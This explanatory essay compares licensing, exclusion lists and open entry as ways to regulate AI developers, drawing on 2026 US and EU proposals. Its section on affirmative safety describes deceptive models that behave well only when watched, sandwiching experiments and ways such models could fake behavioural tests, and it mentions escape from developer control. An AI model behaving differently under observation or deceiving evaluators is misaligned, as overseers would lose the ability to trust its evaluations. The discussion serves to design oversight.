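# Positive qualification criteria for AI developers compared with exclusion lists

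## What it means to admit or to exclude an AI developer

A government can regulate who builds and sells advanced artificial intelligence with roughly three kinds of rule. Positive qualification allows a developer to build and sell only after it shows that it meets stated criteria. An exclusion list allows every developer to operate except those the government has named, either individually or as a class, such as firms controlled by a given country. Open entry with a power to stop allows any developer to operate until an authority proves a specific danger.

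In the United States the choice is still open. The Trump administration has mostly relied on voluntary arrangements. The lawyer Jonathan Tam, in *United States* (2026), describes several bipartisan proposals in Congress for audits, tests before deployment and powers to shut a system down, none of which had become law by late November 2026. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

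### One company under each rule

A hypothetical company, Larkfield, has trained a large language model and wants to sell access to it. The regulator has never heard of Larkfield. The company is on no list and has published no test results, and nobody outside it knows whether the model is dangerous.

Under positive qualification, the regulator rejects Larkfield because the required evidence is missing, even if it has no suspicions about the firm. Under an exclusion list, Larkfield can start selling the same day because neither its name nor its owner's country is on the list. It can also start selling the same day under open entry. The two permissive rules differ if officials later begin to worry about the model. Under open entry with a power to stop, officials can gather evidence about the model and halt it if they prove it is dangerous. Under an exclusion list alone, they would have to add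 Larkfield itself to the list, on whatever grounds the law behind the list allows.

All three rules are already used outside AI. American drug law works by qualification. A manufacturer may not market a new drug across state lines until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it as safe and effective, and a federal appeals court confirmed in *Edison Pharmaceutical Co., Inc. v. Food and Drug Administration* (1975) that the drug's sponsor must prove this. The ban on Huawei equipment is an exclusion list. Since 2022 the Federal Communications Commission has refused to authorise new equipment from Huawei and a few other named Chinese companies, while a manufacturer it has not named can still apply in the ordinary way. Dietary supplements come close to open entry. Most go on sale in the United States without approval, and if the FDA wants to remove one from sale as unsafe, the government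 bears the burden of proof.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has sent members of Congress a draft AI bill that resembles the supplement rule. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to seek an order from a federal judge in Washington. Large developers would still have to test their models, publish safety plans and submit to regular outside review. Open entry can therefore come with many duties, but its distinguishing feature is that the government cannot stop a model merely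 because its safety is in doubt.

### Burden and standard of proof

The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence does not settle the question. Suppose two competent laboratories test Larkfield's model, and one reports a dangerous skill at cyberattack while the other finds none. With these same results, Larkfield stays off the market if it carries the burden and stays on the market if the authority does.

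The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be, which is separate from who has the burden of providing it. A regulator could put the burden on Larkfield and then accept a two-page summary of the firm's own tests, or it could insist on trials by outsiders that a second team has repeated. Both regimes are positive qualification, but they would admit very different sets of companies. An authority that must prove a company is dangerous before adding it to an exclusion list might need only a reasonable suspicion, or it might need to convince a judge.

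Drug law separates the burden of proof from the standard of proof. *Edison Pharmaceutical* records that the FDA can refuse an application if the sponsor has failed to submit "substantial evidence" that the drug will have its claimed effect. The sponsor's duty to submit is the burden, and "substantial evidence" is the standard. The drug statute, *P.L. 75–717* (1938), as Congress later amended it, also lets officials withdraw an approval when new evidence leaves a drug "not shown to be safe". That is much easier to establish than that the drug is unsafe, because it is true even of a drug about which too little is known.

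The D.C. Circuit (1972) noted that before 1962, officials could withdraw a drug's approval only if they found the drug unsafe. They asked Congress for wider grounds, and Congress added a lack of substantial evidence that the drug works. A drug of doubtful value that was already on sale had been fairly secure, but after the change it could lose its approval. A regime for AI would face the same choice about grounds both when a developer applies for admission and when a model is already in use.

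Much of the evidence about AI models comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. For example, a benchmark might give a system several hundred faulty computer programs and score it by the share it repairs correctly. Benchmarks already have a limited role in American policy. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the order directs agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process that measures a system's cyber capabilities to determine whether it is a "covered frontier model". The government then invites the developer of a covered model to hand it over for a review of up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.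 The score therefore determines which models the government asks to see early. Under positive qualification, a score could determine whether the developer may operate at all, so the same kind of test would have greater consequences.

### Judging the company, the model or the use

So far we have treated Larkfield and its model as admitted or excluded together, but a regulator has to decide which of them it is judging. It could examine who owns the company, how well it guards its secrets and how it vets its staff. It could examine what the model can do. Or it could regulate only uses of the model, such as a bank's reliance on it to decide on loans. This choice is independent of the choice among the three rules, since a government could require qualification of companies, models or uses.

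Most proposals aim at frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability. "Near the highest capability" is hard to apply in court, so lawmakers pick something they can count, usually computing power, revenue or spending. New York's RAISE Act, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must register with the state by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's framework, as Baker Botts describes it, would cover a firm that trains very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Definitions have multiplied. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses five attempts to define "frontier model" or a similar term, from only three legal measures.

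*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the fullest argument for judging the company. It starts with the problems of applying a law to models. Its example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and in its later form only those whose training compute also cost at least $100 million. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, the same month OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons before it answers and does better on many tasks the longer it is allowed to compute. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. If capability comes increasingly from computation after training, the number of training operations becomes a less reliable measure of what a model can do.

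It is also unclear how to count computing power. The rules might or might not include the computing power developers use to generate training data with AI systems, and they might count a run twice if it crashed and started again. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that two states could decide these questions differently, so the same model would be covered in one and exempt in the other. Companies would also have a reason to stay just under the threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) identifies some ways they could do this: if the rules count only the final end-to-end training run, or leave out discarded branches and repeated computations, a developer can hide a substantial part of its work from the regulator.

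A law could target dangerous properties directly, covering any model that can, say, deceive its developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that researchers do not yet agree on how to measure such properties, and that developers would have an incentive not to look for them. The second objection seems stronger, because measurement may improve, but firms will still be tempted to skip a test if doing so lets them escape regulation.

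Some risks come from the developer as a whole rather than from any one model, and an inspector who looked at each model separately could miss them. A developer might fail to protect a powerful algorithm from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also own a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it, which would be dangerous if used together.

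Regulating uses works no better, in their account. If a model has learned in training to deceive people, the customer who buys it can hardly detect this and may be the victim. Rules on use also apply very widely. Under HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, a business that advertised a job on social media might have needed to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the ad.

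Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating developers because they think frontier AI is more like banking than drug manufacturing. A pill does not usually become riskier because of what its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to judge the pill. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its processes fail, so American regulators supervise the bank. In Ball and Ramakrishnan's view, a widely used AI model likewise needs constant monitoring against new attacks, and a breach in one of a developer's systems can compromise the others. Their illustrative definition covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

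Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, but courts and regulators have long experience of seeing through such arrangements, and with so few firms at the frontier the attempt would be obvious. The second, more serious objection is that if dangerous capabilities spread to cheaper models, a spending threshold will miss the firms that make them. Larkfield, with no revenue yet and a modest budget, would be outside both New York's law and the $1 billion definition however capable its model was. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that company-based rules might then be inadequate. They would still want those rules for frontier firms, but admit they have no very good answer for the others.

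Even for frontier AI, the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on a draft report to California, preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to developer-level ones for the time being. The institute argued that a threshold should be clear, measurable and verifiable and should track the risk, and that compute, though imperfect, did this best. It accepted that any such number would go out of date and wanted lawmakers to make updating easy. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for mixed tests. Anthropic's framework is one such test, since it has a condition about very large models as well as conditions about money.

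Their argument also does not help choose among the three rules, because it concerns whom a law should cover. They say a covered company's obligations could range from simple disclosure to the kind of operating licence and continuous inspection that a nuclear plant faces, and they take no position on where in that range the obligations should fall.

### Permission to train, to release or to sell

Admitting a developer also means deciding what it has permission to do. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024), a policy analyst at the research organisation RAND, divides the making of a frontier system into three stages: assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it. A government could require a licence for any or all of them. In Smith's example, if all three stages required a licence, Microsoft would need one for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a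 model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. A government could also issue a single licence for the whole process, or license only deployment and make approval depend on how the developer trained the model, which would regulate training without a separate licence.

The stage at which a rule takes effect matters because some harms can occur before a model is released. If thieves steal a model from a badly secured data centre during training, a rule that applies only from public release comes too late. A developer can also use a model internally, including to design its successor, long before any customer sees it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published proposals that address this period. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that they include mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced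 model or deploys it internally. He also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build more advanced ones. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), he wants researchers to spend that time on safety testing and security.

A bill can require permission for both a developer and each of its models. The one that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, chiefly to ban superintelligent AI, would require companies to obtain government authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) adds that each model would need its own approval before deployment, so Larkfield could be authorised as a company and still have its model refused. Executive Order 14409, by contrast, disclaims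 any mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models, in a passage that Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes.

Selling to the government differs from the other stages because the state, as a customer, can be selective without regulating anyone else's purchases. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum on AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the agencies concerned to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. That amounts to a qualification rule for one buyer, within a policy that otherwise requires no licence. The US government can also exclude a supplier at this stage through a supply-chain risk designation, a finding that bars the supplier from some or all federal contracts on security grounds. A designated company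 may lose the Pentagon as a customer but remain free to train its next model and sell it to the public.

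## The case for admitting only developers who qualify

Supporters of positive qualification have to explain why a firm such as Larkfield, which may be honest, should wait until it has convinced a regulator. They rely partly on the history of medicine.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for an approval regime for frontier AI, begins with Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid version of a common treatment for strep throat that a chemist at the S.E. Massengill company made in 1937. The company's laboratory checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested it for toxicity before the company shipped 633 crates around the United States. After doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths, an American Medical Association laboratory found that it contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve what was left, but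 more than 100 people died. The disaster led Congress to pass the 1938 drug law, which required approval before sale.

An exclusion list could hardly have stopped Elixir Sulfanilamide, because even its maker did not know it was poisonous. Authorities did use their power to stop its sale, but only after deaths had shown the danger. A rule requiring a toxicity test before sale would have caught the problem. Qualification is harder to apply to AI developers in one respect, because a test for the poison existed in 1937, but no single test can show that a language model is safe.

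The FDA could physically collect a product it had recalled, but no authority can recall an AI model once its weights are public, as TechCentral points out. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. They are in effect one computer file, and whoever copies the file has the model. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, *Frontier AI Regulation*, 2023). The argument is weaker for a model that stays on its developer's own computers, because officials can reverse its release, though they cannot undo what a customer has already done with it. In June 2026, when the US government put two Anthropic models under export controls, the company disabled both worldwide overnight.

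A second argument is that the developer holds the evidence about a model's dangers. It knows what data went into the model, what its own tests found and which tests it skipped. Under open entry, an official who wants to prove a danger has to get this information from a firm with good reason to withhold it. Ball and Ramakrishnan worried that developers would avoid looking for dangerous properties if finding them brought regulation. Qualification reverses that incentive, because a firm that has not looked has no evidence to submit. *Certified Safe* adds that firms will test more because a regulator will usually want more evidence than the firm would on its own. As a sign that firms may test less when left alone, it cites a 2024 press report that OpenAI pressed its safety team to rush a model's testing to meet a launch date.

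An exclusion list can also miss a bad actor that the regulator has never encountered. Officials list a company because of its owner, its country or its record, and Larkfield has no record. Even a company with good motives can train a dangerous model without knowing it because, as Anderljung and colleagues stress, dangerous capabilities can appear in a model without anyone intending or predicting them.

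*Certified Safe* argues that lawsuits by victims would probably not restrain developers enough if Congress relied on them instead. A victim would have to prove that the developer was negligent in building a system that nobody understands well, and the damage might exceed everything the company owns. A firm worth $2 billion would lose no more if its model caused $200 billion of damage than if it caused $2 billion.

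### Affirmative safety

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) turns these arguments into a principle. Under it, a company that develops or deploys high-risk AI must present positive evidence that its activities keep risks below an acceptable level. It is not enough for the company to say that nobody has found clear evidence of danger.

The regulator, not the company, would choose the categories of risk and set a threshold for each. This follows nuclear power, where a reactor's designer must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. For AI, Wasil and colleagues suggest thresholds of 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and for a widespread loss of human control, 1 in 10,000 for a large increase in discrimination, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. They offer these figures only as illustrations. Such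 thresholds would be much harder to apply to AI than to reactors. The reactor figure is a rate per year, but the AI figures have no period attached, so Larkfield could not tell whether 1 in 100,000 applied to each year, each model or the whole life of the company. It would also have trouble calculating its risk, since there is no history of similar accidents to work from.

Perhaps for this reason, Wasil and colleagues give much weight to whether developers understand their systems. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen seals erode on earlier flights that landed safely, and Feynman argued that the safe landings proved little because nobody understood the erosion. By the same logic, model behavior that the developer cannot explain counts against the application, even if it caused no harm.

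There are three kinds of technical evidence. Behavioural evidence is about the model's outputs. It includes the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model, and it is stronger when the tests are more numerous and varied. In an experiment called sandwiching, a novice gives an AI system feedback as it learns a task. An expert then checks whether the system has learned the task properly or has learned to give wrong answers that the novice would believe. If it has learned to give such answers, the training method has failed to prevent deception.

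Cognitive evidence concerns what happens inside the model. Two models can behave identically in every test even if one follows instructions only when it infers that someone is watching. Wasil and colleagues would give a developer perhaps 100 models that behave alike, an unknown number of them deceptive, and ask it to identify the deceptive ones using only tools that inspect the models' internals. A developer might also have to predict how its model will behave in unfamiliar situations.

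Developmental evidence comes from how the developer built the system. Ideally, it would be a mathematical proof that a training process, piece of hardware or section of code has some safety property.

Wasil and colleagues are frank about how little of this existed when they wrote. Research on model internals had not yet produced anything that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, few formal guarantees covered frontier systems, and even the behavioural evidence had to reckon with models that were highly vulnerable to adversarial attack. Applied strictly in 2024, then, the principle would have admitted nobody. A regulator who wanted to admit somebody would have had to accept behavioural evidence on its own, which is the kind a deceptive model can most easily fake. (Some critics think that nobody can ever prove a general-purpose model safe, but the principle requires only a risk below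 a threshold, which is a smaller claim.)

The organisational evidence is easier to gather. A developer would have to show that its weights are hard to steal and that it has a good safety culture. Inspectors already assess safety culture at nuclear plants by visiting the site, reading documents, interviewing and surveying staff, and examining how managers have made decisions. The developer might also need a plan to warn government officials as well as its own leadership in an emergency, and a way to quickly halt an experiment or withdraw access to a model. An inspector could check all of this at Larkfield within weeks, though these checks would not show what the model can do.

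The AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology already gives American developers voluntary guidance on many of these matters. It recommends that companies stop development if catastrophic risks are present, but it doesn't set a level of acceptable risk. Affirmative safety would set that level and make it binding, though only for the most capable systems.

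### One application, from filing to approval

*Certified Safe* shows what such a regime might look like. It adapts the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) process for certifying new types of aircraft and invents an agency, the Federal AI Administration, to run the scheme. Suppose the scheme is law and Larkfield is planning its next model.

Larkfield first talks to the agency informally and then reports how much computing power it intends to use. Projects below a threshold of 10^26 operations can normally go ahead without approval, though the agency can still require it for a project with an unusual feature, such as a new architecture. Larkfield plans to use three times the threshold, so it needs permission before it starts training.

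The application for that permission has five parts:

1. the model's design and training data, and how Larkfield means to deploy it;
2. a timetable for training, with the computing power for each stage;
3. forecasts of what the model will be able to do at various points during training, with a margin of error;
4. the safety measures that will be in place, with some allowance for a model more capable than expected;
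5. the security of the data centres and of everything else that touches the model.

A board reviews the application. Its members are independent machine-learning experts, senior agency officials and any consultants the board asks for. If they cannot verify the reasoning behind the forecasts, they will probably reject the application. Larkfield has reasons to forecast honestly, because forecasting too high commits it to expensive security it does not need, and forecasting too low may lead the board to interrupt training later.

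Once Larkfield is authorised, it trains the model under observation. It tests the model at the agreed points, and if the results fall outside the margin, it must revise its forecasts and may have to tighten its security. The board can also order a pause, for instance if the model matches the best in the world a third of the way through training and is still improving quickly.

Meanwhile, to prepare for the final decision, the agency leads work on a list of requirements the model must meet before release, and Larkfield plans experiments to show that it meets each one. In aviation these lists are very specific. A twin-engined aircraft must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent at a set point after take-off, and the Airbus A380 had to meet 32 special conditions because of its unusual design. An AI model that could browse the internet by itself might also have to meet a special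 condition, such as reliably obeying the files that specify which parts of a website automated visitors may access. The requirements would also depend on the intended use, so a model for a few trusted employees would face fewer tests for bias than one for the public.

After training, Larkfield runs the experiments and submits the results as they come in. It must try to elicit the model's worst behaviour, using whatever methods future users would have. Officials have full access to the model's internals. They watch some of the experiments and repeat a sample, preferably without telling Larkfield which ones. If no single experiment can show whether the model meets a requirement, Larkfield must build a structured argument from several kinds of evidence. If the board is still not satisfied, it can ask for more evidence or find that the model does not qualify as it stands. Larkfield may then change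 the model, which requires repeating many of the tests, or propose a narrower deployment to which the failed requirement does not apply.

The approval certificate lists the conditions under which Larkfield may deploy the model, and any other deployment is illegal. Larkfield must keep testing the model as new techniques appear, report incidents of harm and admit inspectors. The certificate does not expire, but the agency can suspend or revoke it, or fine the company.

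Larkfield therefore bears the burden of proof at every gate, and the standard of proof is whatever the board has written into the list. That list is the weakest point of the design. *Certified Safe* grades twelve practical obstacles by severity and puts two central tasks in its worst category, "deep": writing a list of requirements that would ensure safety, and finding experiments that demonstrate each one. The people who wrote aircraft standards had decades of accidents to learn from, whereas a list for AI may leave out a danger because it has not happened yet.

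Firms may also cheat. Volkswagen put devices in 11 million vehicles that reduced emissions in laboratory tests but not on the road. In 2015 an employee defied his supervisors and told regulators about the devices. A developer could similarly submit one model for approval and deploy another, or secretly use an uncertified model inside the company. *Certified Safe* also classes this as a deep problem, and suggests legal protection for whistleblowers as one defence.

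The whole design rests on the FAA's record, which is good but needs careful reading. *Certified Safe* points out that American commercial aviation had only two fatalities between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. That figure leaves out the 346 people who died in Indonesia and Ethiopia aboard two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, a type the FAA had certified. Boeing had persuaded the agency to waive one requirement and had concealed what it knew about unsafe systems. It later paid more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal fraud charge. Approval therefore depends on the applicant's honesty more than its advocates might like, although the regulator would have seen even less of Boeing's evidence under the other two rules.

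### When licensing seemed premature

Some supporters of licensing have wanted other measures to come first. "Frontier AI Regulation", by Anderljung and colleagues, was an early and detailed treatment of the idea, and its 24 authors included some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper proposed that experts and governments first develop safety standards, that developers give regulators more information, and that the state then find ways to enforce the standards. Anderljung and colleagues thought voluntary certification would help but would probably be insufficient. Another option was for an authority to punish violations after the fact. Licensing was the strictest option, and they thought it suited only the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate.

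In their view, the systems of 2023 did not meet that description, and licensing them might have imposed burdens out of proportion to the risk. But they thought regulators should assume that the next generation could be dangerous enough to need some kind of regulation. If licensing came, they expected developers to need a licence to deploy a system, similar to a drug approval, and possibly another to develop one.

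They had made licensing conditional, and by the summer of 2026 many people in the industry thought the time for outside testing had come. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outside scrutiny of frontier models before public release, and bodies that could certify compliance and limit access to systems that were too dangerous. US officials privately conceded that a wholly hands-off approach was untenable, because fears about cyberattacks had already forced them to improvise restrictions twice that summer. This helps to meet the first condition, evidence of possible large-scale harm, but does much less to meet the second. The improvised restrictions may have worked badly, but a better-designed power to stop could still be adequate, as supporters of open entry argue.

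### A standards body, a charter and a declaration

The proposal with the most industry support came from Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, in July 2026. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* calls for the United States to create a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices Wall Street with industry funding and federal oversight. On 1 October, Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, released a much more demanding plan, the National AI Charter Act, which is modelled on national banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains that the plan is a framework and has not yet been introduced as a bill. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already contains a qualification rule, the conformity assessment,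 but the EU has postponed it.

| | Hassabis's standards body | Jayapal's charter | EU conformity assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | Industry-funded body under US government oversight | Congress for companies worth $1 billion or more; a new federal authority for the rest | In most cases the provider itself; for some systems an outside assessor |
| Criteria | Tests for cyber, biological and other high-risk capabilities, and for deception | Safety, plus rules on ownership, board seats, labour and data | Risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security |
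| Coverage | Models above a benchmark score, from any country, open or closed | Every "AI company", a term the framework leaves undefined | Listed high-risk uses, and AI in certain regulated products |
| Consequence of failure | None in law at first; later, no deployment in the US | No right to operate; no release for a high-risk system that fails | No lawful sale in the EU; possible fines and withdrawal |

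Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, which is also the longest review that Executive Order 14409 provides for. The plan would become positive qualification once the testing had proved "effective and robust", when passing would become a condition of entering the US market. He does not explain who would decide that the testing had met that standard, or what score would count as a pass. He told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), that he wanted the body running before the end of the year, with a majority of independent experts on its board.

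The voluntary stage has a well-known weakness, which is the lack of enforcement. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, pointed to international standards bodies in banking and finance that worked because breaking their rules carried real penalties. TechCentral quotes him as arguing that voluntary compliance produces "only a suggestion, not a standard". The later, compulsory stage would be hard to apply to foreign developers. A US body could keep a Chinese model off the American market, but Hassabis does not explain how it would make Chinese companies submit their models, and some of those companies publish their weights for anyone to download. Anthropic's Amodei shares the aim but would prefer a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models.

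The timing of the checks also matters. Hassabis's body would test a finished model shortly before release, while *Certified Safe* would have had officials at Larkfield from before training began. A 30-day review takes much less of the company's time, but it doesn't cover theft during training or internal use of the model. Hassabis would encourage good cybersecurity and the vetting of key staff as best practice, but wouldn't make them conditions of entry.

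Jayapal's framework covers the company as well as the model. A company would need a charter, renewable every ten years, and would have to demonstrate the safety of any high-risk system in an isolated government testing facility before releasing it. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. Many of the remaining conditions have little to do with preventing catastrophe. Chartered companies would have to recognise unions and bargain with them, pay for the copyrighted works they use and stay out of search and social media, and none could own both AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them. Google would have to break itself up to meet those terms, even if its models were safe.

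Supporters see qualification requirements as ordinary. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, observed that banks, drug makers and nuclear operators have long had to accept public terms before doing business. But a reader can accept her argument for public terms without accepting the argument for affirmative safety, or vice versa. If a charter depends on twenty conditions, a refusal is also much weaker evidence that the company is dangerous.

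The EU's rule looks the strictest on paper, but in practice it is the least strict when a system enters the market. The AI Act lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and the marking of exams. Before selling a system for one of these uses, its provider must meet the Act's requirements, write technical documentation showing that it does, and sign a declaration. For most of the listed uses, no official has to approve the system. An outside assessor may be necessary for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need one, such as many medical devices. The provider must therefore hold the evidence but also judges it, and an authority that disagrees has to intervene afterwards.

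These duties were due to apply from August 2026 to the listed uses and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products. An amending law, in force since July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Even after the duties apply, Larkfield could sell general access to its model without a conformity assessment, because the Act has separate, lighter rules for general-purpose models. A company that built a hiring tool on Larkfield's model would need an assessment.

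### Incumbents and newcomers

The most common objection to qualification is that it protects established companies. The costs of an application are harder for a small firm to bear than for Google, and large firms can lobby for requirements they already meet. A regulator can also favour established companies without any lobbying. *Certified Safe* cites research on product approval which found that firms with many earlier products tend to get faster decisions and need less evidence. Larkfield would not have this advantage, because the regulator would not know it.

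Hassabis's design invites this suspicion more than most because the leading laboratories would probably supply most of the money and help develop the first tests. A newcomer that reached the frontier would then take tests that its competitors had influenced. Hassabis partly addresses this problem by including independent experts and representatives of open-source developers on the board, and by having the body eventually write secret tests of its own. He also expects the label "Frontier Lab" to bring prestige and presents this as an attraction. But if customers came to treat the label as a mark of quality, companies without it could lose business even though no rule excluded them.

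Another drawback is delay, though experience in medicine suggests that approval gets quicker as regulators and companies learn. The FDA's median review time for a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. But *Certified Safe* estimates that no AI developer's lead lasts more than a year. An 11-month wait would use up nearly all of that lead, and a small company with one product and no revenue might not survive the wait. *Certified Safe* lists the effect of such delays on American leadership in AI among the deep problems it identifies.

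Defenders of qualification usually reply that small companies would be exempt. They argue that only very expensive models would need approval, and that anyone who can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training can afford the paperwork. Hassabis would exempt non-frontier models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies for new entrants, which *Certified Safe* would fund through fees on applicants. The FDA already gets about half of its budget for medical product safety from industry fees. *Certified Safe* rates the burden on newcomers as "shallow", its mildest grade.

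That grade seems too generous, because of another problem that *Certified Safe* itself rates as deep. In 2024 it cost over $150 million to train a model with the capabilities that 10^26 operations then implied. The computing power needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months as developers improved their methods, and the computing a dollar could buy was doubling about every two years. Over four years, the first trend reduces the computing power needed by a factor of 64, and the second reduces its price by a factor of four. Together they cut the cost of the same capability by a factor of about 250, to roughly $600,000. *Certified Safe* cites a published forecast in the same range, of $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. Something similar had already happened on a smaller scale, when a model from late 2023 with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable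 numbers in a network, outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion.

As computing gets cheaper, more small companies exceed a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations and lose their exemption. Better methods also let companies build equally capable models with far fewer operations, so dangerous models fall below the threshold. The agency would want to raise the threshold for the first reason and lower it for the second. Exempting small developers therefore leaves a gap, which grows over time if the exemption is based on computing power or money.

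An exemption based on benchmarks, like Hassabis's, handles part of this better. If Larkfield built a model that scored above the line, the rule would cover it however little it had cost. But someone would have to run the benchmarks to find out, and a company that would rather remain exempt has no reason to volunteer. Hassabis also wants the qualifying scores to keep pace with AI capabilities, which creates another problem. If the scores rise each year, a model that needed a test in 2026 might not need one in 2028, although it would be just as useful to someone planning a cyberattack.

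Hassabis himself told Axios that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have today's dangerous cyber capabilities and far graver biological and nuclear ones. Many of those models would by then be some way behind the frontier, so a rule limited to frontier models would miss them. The June shutdown offers a small piece of evidence for this concern. Officials acted after Amazon researchers got one of Anthropic's new models to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code to exploit them. TechCentral reports that Anthropic responded by showing that less capable models from its rivals could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the comparison, but if it was right, such a rule would have missed those models.

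Jayapal's charter has no such gap, since a start-up would need one too, but this leaves it fully open to the objection about newcomers. The sensible course is probably somewhere between the two. *Certified Safe* mentions a system of tiers, with simple reporting at the bottom and full certification at the top. Larkfield might, for example, have to submit its model to a short screening for specific dangerous skills, paid for by the larger applicants, and go through the whole process only if the screening found one. The thresholds would have to stay fixed to those skills and not move as frontier models improve. This would spare most small companies most of the cost. However, the system would then depend on the screening test, since a false pass would put a dangerous model on the market with hardly any further scrutiny.

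## The case for excluding named developers

An exclusion list spares every company it does not name the applications, fees and delays that come with qualification.

Exclusion lists can take effect faster than qualification criteria. The clearest example is in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. The NDAA is the annual law that sets policy for the US military, and Kraus (2026) notes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has happened in these acts. Section 1532 gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to order the removal of AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek from the department's systems. Section 1533 required a framework for assessing AI models on their merits, to be written by June 2027, and set a deadline of January 2028 for assessing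 the department's major systems, about two years after the act became law.

Lists are also cheap to apply and fairly clear. The Pentagon does not have to run tests to know that DeepSeek made a model, and a contractor's purchasing department can check a name without hiring a machine-learning expert. The government can also use a list to share information that only it has. An American supplier may not know that a small foreign customer makes parts for military drones until the government lists that customer.

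Listing is fast partly because it can require very little proof. In November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, to its Entity List, which restricts what foreign firms can buy from the United States. Investigators suspected Megaspeed of smuggling Nvidia's AI chips into China, which the company denied. Eastland and Diaz, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, quote the department's reason, a "significant risk" that Megaspeed and six other firms were diverting chips or would do so. The department did not have to show that they had diverted any. This low standard of proof helps a government act against firms that hide their conduct, but it also harms firms that the government has misjudged.

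The other main argument is about who controls the developer, which a performance test may not reveal. Suppose a company that answers to shareholders in Ohio submits a model identical to one from a company that answers to a government. That government can order the second company to alter its model next month, or to hand over whatever its customers have typed into it. Both models would get the same score, because the test measures only their current behavior and the concern is what their owners will do later.

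A senior State Department official said in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get advanced American chips illegally, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*. These claims are not proof, and a court might want much more evidence, but buyers of military software do not usually wait for a conviction before choosing another supplier.

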